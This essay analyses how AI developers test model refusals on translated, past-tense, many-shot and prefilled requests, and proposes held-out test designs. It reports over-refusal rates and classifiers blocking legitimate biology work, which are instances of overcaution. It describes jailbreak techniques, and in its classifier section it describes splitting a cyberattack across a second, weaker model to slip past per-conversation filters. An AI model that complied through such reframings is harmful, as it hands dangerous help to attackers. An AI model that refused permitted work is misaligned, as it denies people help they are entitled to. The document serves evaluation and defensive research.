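Instruction-following had generalized to other languages, but InstructGPT had no refusal training that could generalize with it. This result encouraged Ouyang and colleagues, but it was also an early warning of mismatched generalization and a reason to test refusals in other languages.

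The InstructGPT paper contains evidence against assuming that good behavior generalizes. The model sometimes accepted false assumptions in its instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because the training data contained few such prompts. In their toxicity tests, the model wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared, and when they asked for toxic text, it wrote far more toxic text than GPT-3.

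By March 2023, OpenAI was describing its models as still "quite brittle" after reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the company could not have assumed that refusal would hold up on every input. It may have skipped particular tests because it expected refusal to hold up on most inputs, but this is an inference, because OpenAI never gave that reason.

### Who wrote the requests

Another explanation is that testers mostly wrote direct requests in English. Their use of English is well documented. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They generally told the contractors to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, though some contractors used a translation service for simple instructions in other languages. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's red teamers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that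 this probably influenced how they tested the model.

The claim that the requests were direct is much weaker. Two of the seven prompts in the GPT-4 system card give the model a text to continue instead of asking a plain question. OpenAI's testers also looked for unusual inputs. Workers tried to get around GPT-4's refusals, and OpenAI then trained the model on their ratings of its answers. The company reported that this made the model more robust but did not solve the problem, and it published an example of an attack using a misleading system message that still worked on the released model.

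These inputs may have gone untested more because of how OpenAI organized the work than because of how inventive the testers were. OpenAI chose experts for their knowledge of subjects such as nuclear risk, economics and healthcare, and it divided its automated tests by type of harm. With the work divided this way, testers could cover every subject without trying another language if nobody was assigned to do so. This explanation fits OpenAI's documents but is still an inference. OpenAI acknowledged only that its choice of experts probably favored risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

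### Whether the tests cost too much

Safety testing takes time and money, but no developer gave cost as the reason for leaving out any of these four kinds of input. Ouyang and colleagues did cite cost as their reason for having only one person label most comparisons between answers.

OpenAI could easily have translated the requests, since it had already used a machine translation service to put a large set of exam questions into many languages. Scoring the answers would have been harder. The exam questions were multiple-choice, so a program could check whether GPT-4 had picked the right letter in any language. A reply to a harmful request is free text, which someone has to translate back and judge.

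The amount of human judging was still manageable. Yong, Menghini and Bach's study of 12 languages produced 6,240 answers for people to label. For GPT-4's release, OpenAI had people compare the model's answers with GPT-3.5's on 5,214 ordinary prompts, with banned and sensitive requests filtered out, to see which answers users would prefer. OpenAI could therefore pay for human judgment on about this scale, and it used that judgment to measure helpfulness.

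Cost is an even weaker explanation for the missing past-tense tests. The requests stay in English, so the existing judges would have worked without translation. To reduce over-refusal, OpenAI was already using models to turn banned requests into very similar harmless ones, which it then trained GPT-4 to answer. The same method could have put 100 requests into the past tense, which would have added 100 answers to judge.

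### Longer prompts as a product update

Many-shot prompting became possible when companies gave their models longer context windows. Anil and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, warn that a seemingly innocuous update like this can introduce weaknesses that developers did not anticipate or explore before release.

The longest many-shot prompts tested used roughly 270 tokens per example. At that length, the 4,000-token context windows of early 2023 would hold about 15 examples, and Claude's 100,000-token window would hold about 370.

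Anthropic then doubled the context window without treating the change as a new kind of risk, as far as its documents show. It had trained Claude 2 to handle 200,000 tokens but supported only 100,000 until it released Claude 2.1 in November 2023. Anthropic described Claude 2.1 in an appendix to the Claude 2 model card instead of writing a new card, because the underlying model was not new. The appendix's introduction mentions a few updated honesty tests and details of new features. It also warns that the model sometimes missed information in the middle of a long text, which is a problem of usefulness rather than safety.

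Companies took more care when a model could accept a new kind of data. When OpenAI added image input to GPT-4, it wrote in the *GPTV System Card* that models that accept images have a larger "risk surface" than text-only ones. The company gave a small group of users early access, built new tests that combined images and text, and had experts red-team the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, from August 2024, describes additional work on audio because of the "novel risks" of audio.

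Anthropic did the same when Claude 3 gained the ability to read images. Its safety team held conversations about harmful topics using 378 prompts that combined images and text. Claude 3 Opus gave harmless responses to 370 of them (97.9%), and Claude 3 Sonnet to 375 (99.2%). An image looks more like a new way to attack a model than a longer text input does.

A similar explanation may apply to prefilling, but this is only an inference, because no company has said that this is why it did not test prefilled harmful answers. Developers offered prefilling as a way to control the format of answers, and Anthropic's search task shows that its staff thought of opening words as a way to get better results. The explanation doesn't fit the failures on reworded and translated requests, because users could write in the past tense or in Bengali from the day a chatbot was released.

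### No complete list of inputs

Developers can't test every possible input, so every model will have some untested weaknesses. OpenAI made a version of this point when it wrote that its red teaming was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks. But a developer can always test a sample, so this limit doesn't explain why companies left these four kinds of input untested.

The number of tests grows quickly only if a developer tries every combination. Suppose a test covers 12 languages, three tenses, answers with and without prefilling, and five different numbers of examples. Testing every combination means 12 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 360 forms of each request, so 500 requests require 180,000 answers. Changing one feature at a time means 18 new forms plus the original, so 500 requests require 9,500 answers. This smaller test would miss failures that appear only in combinations, but it would include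 prefilled, reworded, translated and many-shot requests.

The argument is stronger for some inputs than for others. Developers had good reason to think of testing other languages, because OpenAI had disclosed that gap itself and Meta had called non-English prompts a well-known attack. Hardly anyone had singled out the past tense before July 2024. It was one of countless ways to reword a request, and a developer could have tested 20 others and missed it without being careless. But those 20 tests would probably have shown that refusals depend on wording, even without finding the worst case.

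### Rewards for low failure rates and fewer refusals

Companies had a commercial reason to prefer tests their models did well on. OpenAI advertised its 82% improvement, and Anthropic advertised its doubling. DailyAI describes the Claude models' neutral personality as central to Anthropic's marketing. A company that added difficult inputs to its tests would have had to publish worse results than competitors that left them out.

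There is no direct evidence that wanting a low failure rate led anyone to leave out a test. Some of the evidence points the other way, because a company that cared only about that rate would not have disclosed weaknesses as these companies did. OpenAI published its language gap and a working attack on its own model. Before Anthropic published many-shot prompting, Anil and colleagues had confidentially described it to other AI companies and to academics. Anthropic's main example of a vulnerable model was its own Claude 2.0.

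OpenAI worried that a race between companies could lower safety standards, and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4. This shows that the company knew about competitive pressure, but it doesn't show how that pressure affected its choice of tests.

The documents offer better evidence of pressure from customers who complained about over-refusal. Anthropic wrote that it developed its refusal tests for Claude 3 to measure the models' helpfulness, by finding harmless prompts that they wrongly refused. It used customer feedback to build one set from questions that Claude 2.1 had refused unnecessarily. On XSTest, the rate of wrong refusals fell from 35.1% for Claude 2.1 to 9% for Claude 3 Opus.

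A model that refuses a third of such prompts is frustrating to use, so much of Anthropic's published work on refusals in early 2024 focused on cases where the model refused too much. Tests of harmful requests in unusual forms check for the opposite error, where the model answers a request it should refuse. The first kind of test may have taken time away from the second, but this is an inference.

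### Earlier tests on changed inputs

Developers almost certainly knew about this kind of test, because machine learning researchers had been testing models on unfamiliar inputs for years. In 2020, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS, a collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. In one, a model learns to detect tumors in tissue images from some hospitals and is tested on images from another.

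In the same year, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. It includes invariance tests, in which the tester changes something that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, a program that rates airline reviews as positive or negative should give the same rating if the tester replaces one city's name with another. Testing whether a model refuses a harmful request in both Italian and Zulu applies the same idea.

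Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used related methods on InstructGPT. They tested it on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and on prompts that customers had written for the older GPT-3, which generally weren't phrased as instructions. In another experiment, they divided their raters into five groups, trained a reward model on four groups at a time, and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted the preferences of raters it had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out raters with 69.6%, so most of what it had learned carried over to new people.

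These tests used requests from customers whose data was kept out of training, but they did not hold out any form of request, such as those in a particular language. If nearly all customers write in English, so do nearly all the held-out customers, and a good result is almost no evidence of how the model handles requests in Zulu.

InstructGPT's training data included two of the relevant formats. Some prompts gave the model a few examples before the task, and others gave it the start of a text to continue. These resemble many-shot prompting and prefilling, but people used them to ask for ordinary help. Developers apparently did not use the same formats to test refusals, but unfamiliarity with the formats is a weak explanation for this.

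### Tests that developers may not have published

All of this evidence comes from what companies chose to publish. OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's training method and data, citing competition and safety, and called the system card incomplete. Anthropic wrote that the Claude 3 model card did not cover all of the company's research. Companies also have a legitimate reason not to describe an attack before they can defend against it.

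Many-shot prompting shows that an omission in a model card can mislead readers. Anthropic released Claude 3 and its model card in March 2024. The card's section on long prompts covers reading comprehension and finding information, but not refusal. Anthropic published its many-shot research on April 2, after Anil and colleagues had briefed other companies and put some protections in place. The company must have known about the problem when it released the card, or learned of it within days. A reader who relied on the card alone would probably have concluded that Anthropic had never tested how long prompts affect refusal.

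OpenAI may have made similar fixes without describing them, as Yong, Menghini and Bach suspected it had for requests in Base64. It could also have privately tested requests in Zulu or the past tense, but the models it released often complied with both. If OpenAI ran such tests before release, it either missed the failures or did not fix them before releasing the models.

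## How refusal is tested on unfamiliar inputs now

As of 2026, developers publish refusal results for several languages, long conversations and harmless requests, most of which the first evaluations lacked. The headline results are still mostly averages over inputs that the developer chose. To learn how a model handles a form of request it never trained on, a developer has to keep some forms out of training and report the results for each form separately.

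### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In September 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on single requests, requests with an ambiguous purpose, and conversations in which a simulated user gradually steers the model toward harm. The single requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, none of them low-resource. A second set contains harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the same areas and languages. Anthropic switched off its external safeguards for these tests, so the results describe the model alone or, for the claude.ai website, the model with its system prompt.

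| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests, no system prompt | Same, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47%. A company that builds a product on the model writes its own system prompt, so it doesn't get this protection unless it adds similar instructions.

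Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give closely related practical details. In one case, it declined to name a dose for injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, but many discouraged drug use, and some doctors would probably call them good answers.

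A pooled score can almost completely hide one weak area. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, that model gave harmless answers to 97.84% of harmful requests overall but failed on more than a quarter of those about illegal drugs. Its scores differed minimally across the seven languages, so pooling the languages hid little. Because Anthropic updates the test between releases, the 97.84% isn't directly comparable with Fable 5.1's 94.67%.

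Results for long conversations also vary by subject. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released three weeks after Fable 5.1, did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also tested it as an agent that writes code and operates a computer, again with the extra safeguards off. It helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious tasks least often.

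OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity requests that try to get around refusals, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of successful attempts therefore fell by a factor of almost five. OpenAI lists this among improvements to the model itself, so its external classifiers were probably off during the test. It adds that Astra also resists such attempts better over longer interactions. How much of the improvement carries over to new attacks depends on how closely the test resembles the training data.

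Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the card's alignment section to identify which evaluations it had built after training. It also added that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The revision covers alignment tests in general, but a reader of any refusal score needs the same information.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes tests of gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI tested them on prohibited content and on attempts to get around refusals, and checked them in 14 languages with a knowledge test. That test measures how well a model knows a language, but not whether it refuses harmful requests in it.

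### How to build a held-out test

A held-out test starts with families of changes. Each family is a rule that alters the form of any request without changing its meaning, such as translating it into Welsh, putting it in the past tense or placing it after 100 examples. Someone has to check that a good answer to the new version would also satisfy the original. A request for a birthday poem would fail this check if it were put in the past tense.

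Before training, the developer then divides the families into two groups, trains the model on refusals from one, and leaves the other unused until the model is finished. Dividing the requests at random is not enough, because both groups would then contain Welsh, just as the repair of GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained and tested on requests in the past tense. Close relatives also belong in the same group, because if a model trains on refusals in Xhosa, a good result in Zulu is weak evidence of how it will handle languages unlike either.

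Each harmful request also needs a harmless partner on the same subject and in the same form. For the library chatbot, the partner of "How does it end?" could be "Where is it set?", both in Welsh. If the chatbot refuses both, it is probably refusing Welsh in general. If it answers the second with nonsense, it doesn't understand Welsh well enough for testers to learn much from its refusals.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, show why one rate can't stand in for the other. They tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it gave harmful answers. These are four of the models on OR-Bench, a set of prompts near the border between harmless and harmful:

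| Model | Refused harmless requests | Gave harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata, a Hindi model, refused two in five harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to more than one in nine harmful ones. The rates of harmful answers are less certain, because the two judge models disagreed about them much more than about over-refusal.

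A fair comparison requires the same number of attempts for each family of modified requests and for the unmodified requests. Otherwise, the model's refusals may look weaker on one family only because the developer tried it more often.

The developer finally reports two numbers. If R₁ to R_F are the refusal rates in F families of equal size, they are

average = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_F) / F

worst family = the smallest of R₁, R₂, …, R_F

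Suppose the library's developers apply 20 families to questions about 100 novels, one attempt each. They train on 12 families and hold out the other eight, including Welsh.

| Families | Questions about the ending refused | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 12 families used in training | 100% | 2% |
| 7 held-out families | 100% | 3% |
| Welsh (held out) | 40% | 1% |
| Average of all 20 | 97% | 2.3% |

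The chatbot gives away 60 of the 100 endings when asked in Welsh, but only the worst-family refusal rate of 40% shows this. The average refusal rate is (19 × 100% + 40%) / 20 = 97%, which most people would read as a good score. The average over the eight held-out families alone is 92.5%.

The lowest of 20 measured rates is partly due to chance. If the true rate were 97% in every family, the worst of 20 would typically score about 93% or 94% on 100 questions. A score of 92% could therefore be chance, but 40% is far too low for that. The developers should retest the worst family with new novels before they publish its rate.

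The result also depends on which families the developers held out. If Welsh had been among the 12 training families, the held-out average could have been 100%. Developers can reduce the role of chance by fine-tuning several versions of the model, each with different families left out, much as Ouyang and colleagues left out one group of raters at a time. Even then, the model may do worse on a family that wasn't in the test.

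### How a held-out set wears out

After seeing the 40%, the library's developers would naturally train the chatbot on refusals in Welsh. Suppose its refusal rate in Welsh rises to 99%, which lifts the average to 99.95%. The repair is worthwhile for Welsh readers, but the Welsh score no longer estimates how the chatbot treats a form it hasn't trained on. The chatbot might still reveal most endings to someone who asks in Breton. To find out, the developers need to test it on a family of requests they haven't used.

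Using a held-out set to choose between versions of a model makes its scores less reliable, even if no one trains on it. Suppose 50 versions of a chatbot all have a true refusal rate of 90% on a held-out family of requests. If the developers test each version on 100 questions and keep the one with the highest score, that score will be about 96% on average, assuming the results are independent. The extra six points are due to luck. A program that searches for better training methods can make this worse, because it can compare far more versions than people can.

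Requests from public benchmarks, and discussions of them, end up on web pages that later models train on. A developer can instead keep a private set, look at its results rarely, and replace it after using it to make a decision. Building the tests after training, as OpenAI did for some of its alignment evaluations, rules out direct training on them, but they may still resemble the training data, particularly if the same people wrote both.

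### Newly generated requests

Another remedy is to write new requests for every test. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) automates this. For harmful requests, it has a language model write requests based on a database of real incidents involving AI. It discards requests that are off topic, have an unclear label or are badly written.

A small group of models then answers the surviving requests, and the program uses the results to avoid requests that are too easy in the next round. A second group's answers determine which requests enter the final benchmark. The program favors difficult requests and, above all, those the models disagree on, because a request that every model refuses doesn't help rank them. The ranked models belong to neither group, so the researchers didn't fit the test to them.

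The table compares models' scores on aiXamine, a collection of fixed tests, with their scores on the new requests. The scores are the share of harmful requests that models handled safely, except in the last column, which shows the share of new harmless requests that they answered.

| Model | Safe, fixed tests | Safe, new requests | Harmless answered, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 67.8% |
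| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 96.9% | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Google's Gemini 3 | 93.1% | 55.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 85.6% | 99.1% | 83.9% |

The program deliberately chose difficult requests, which lowers scores, so Gemini 3's fall from 93.1% to 55.5% does not mean that the fixed tests overstated its safety by 38 points. The order of the models is more informative, because it stayed almost the same across three independent runs of the program and with a second judge. Two people who checked a sample of 200 answers agreed with each other and with the judge on 93.5% of them.

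Deniz and colleagues found no relation between the fixed and new rankings. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite, was −0.016. With no ties, this means the rankings put (1 + τ)/2, or 49%, of model pairs in the same order, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Much of that disagreement arose because aiXamine's score averages seven refusal tests with two tests for toxic language in a model's output. A model that refuses a lot does well on the refusal tests but, in this data, tended to do worse on the toxicity tests. Using only the seven refusal tests raised τ to 0.670, which means agreement on about 84% of pairs. Fixed refusal tests therefore predict fairly well which models will handle new requests safely, though they make the differences between models look much smaller.

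The explanation fits HELM Safety, another collection of fixed tests, less well. On the ten models that both collections cover, HELM's overall average had a τ of 0.600 with the new ranking. Counting only refusal lowered τ to 0.511, whereas it raised τ for aiXamine. Both HELM figures are imprecise because they are based on only ten models.

A larger version of Google's Gemma 3 also did worse than a smaller one on the new requests. The 27-billion-parameter model handled 85.5% of them safely, compared with 93.8% for the one-billion-parameter model. On the fixed tests, the two differed by about one point. On a separate set of requests, the researchers saw the larger model add an ethical warning and then supply the harmful content in full.

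In this study, models that were safer on harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. The correlation between the safety rate and the share of harmless requests answered was about −0.6 across the 14 models in the main results. This may differ from Al Hasan and Biswas's result because the two studies tested different kinds of models. Al Hasan and Biswas's 21 models include weak ones, such as Airavata, that do badly on both measures. Deniz and colleagues mostly ranked stronger models, for which being stricter may be the main way to become safer. Under either result, a developer has to measure both the safety rate and the share of harmless requests answered.

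In a separate privacy test, researchers gave models documents containing invented personal data and tried to extract it with six forms of request. GPT-5 withheld the data in 52.5% of cases overall, but that average hides large differences between the forms. It never revealed the data in response to one form and revealed it 93.4% of the time in response to another. The six forms are fixed templates, so anyone could repeat the comparison on a new model without generating new requests.

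Newly generated requests keep a model from relying on memorized questions, but they don't replace held-out attack families. The program varies the subject and wording of its requests, and a model could do well on all of them and still fail when a request is translated into Zulu or follows 256 examples of compliance.

### Combined changes

A model may also refuse a request changed in any one of several ways but comply when the changes are combined. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) reported this in April for gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model. They tested three known ways of reframing a request on ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm. The attack success rate was 14.3% with one change and 71.4% with all three. They argue that safety training covers the individual changes but not their combinations, as mismatched generalization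 would predict.

The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. In the published comparison, 14.3% is one in seven and 71.4% is five in seven, so the rates appear to count the seven categories rather than the 70 prompts. If so, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the methods worked equally well. The comparison also tests only one of the three changes alone, so it doesn't establish that the model resisted the other two. One pair of changes did as well as all three together.

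Shida and colleagues suggest that combined changes overload the model's reasoning about safety, leaving it less able to apply its rules, but they did not measure this. A lack of training examples for the combinations would also explain the result. A developer could test that explanation by training the model on combinations and checking whether the failures disappear.

Testing combinations of changes is practical if a developer stops at pairs. Twenty families of changes make 190 pairs, and 100 requests for each pair produce 19,000 answers, which an automatic judge can handle. The developer would train the model on refusals for single changes and some pairs, then test it on pairs left out of training.

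### Relying on classifiers

Because refusal will sometimes fail, developers who run their own models can also use a classifier to block any conversation whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Some classifiers read the model's activations instead of the text, and OpenAI added this kind for cybersecurity with GPT-5.6.

The argument for classifiers is that a harmful answer contains much the same information however the user obtained it, so a classifier that reads the answer doesn't need to recognize the trick. For example, the instructions a model gives in response to a past-tense question look like those it would give in response to a direct one. A developer can also change a classifier's threshold without retraining the model, and can use the classifier only for the most dangerous subjects.

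Anthropic's products already depend on this approach. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anthropic makes Fable available to everyone because it has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organizations must apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

These safeguards have performed well in tests. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Claude Fable 5.1 to produce working cyberattacks on known software flaws. According to Anthropic, the testers never obtained one from Fable 5.1 alone. They reported 11 possible breaches, but in all of them the model had given only help that Anthropic's policy permits, such as fixes and explanations. In four of these cases, the testers obtained a working attack after a second, weaker model supplied the critical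 steps. A classifier that evaluates each conversation separately will have difficulty detecting this method because no single conversation looks harmful.

In another test, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker got useful information on two dual-use questions and no harmful ones. Anthropic called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards of the earlier Claude Fable 5 "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

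The main drawback is that classifiers also block legitimate work. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards to reduce false alarms, so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology conversations, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It kept blocking dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and it expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests. Anthropic's over-refusal test leaves the classifiers out, so a model can have an over-refusal rate of 0% even if the classifiers block a biologist's legitimate requests.

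Classifiers can also fail on the same inputs as the model. The filter in front of OpenAI's o1 models blocked far fewer requests in the past tense than in the present. A classifier that reads activations could miss harmful requests in low-resource languages, since such requests often produce a weaker signal inside the model.

When a model and its filter share blind spots, their combined protection is weaker than an estimate from their separate scores. Suppose the library adds a filter to the earlier chatbot that reveals endings only in Welsh, 60% of the time. The filter misses 60% of revealed endings in Welsh and 2% in the other 19 families. On average, the chatbot fails on 3% of questions and the filter misses 4.9% of revealed endings. Multiplying these averages gives a combined failure rate of about 0.15%. But the chatbot fails only in Welsh, where the ending still gets through on 60% ×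 60% = 36% of questions. Over all 20 families, that is 1.8%, or 12 times the estimate. A developer therefore has to run the held-out test on the whole system as well as on the model alone.

None of this protects a model that people can download, because anyone who runs it can leave the classifier out. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, helps only those who choose to use it.

A downloadable model should be judged by its score with every external safeguard off. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can reasonably rely more on classifiers in a few dangerous fields, provided it also tests the classifiers on unfamiliar inputs. It still needs the model to refuse reliably in other areas, because a classifier for biology and cybersecurity won't block a request for help with stalking someone.
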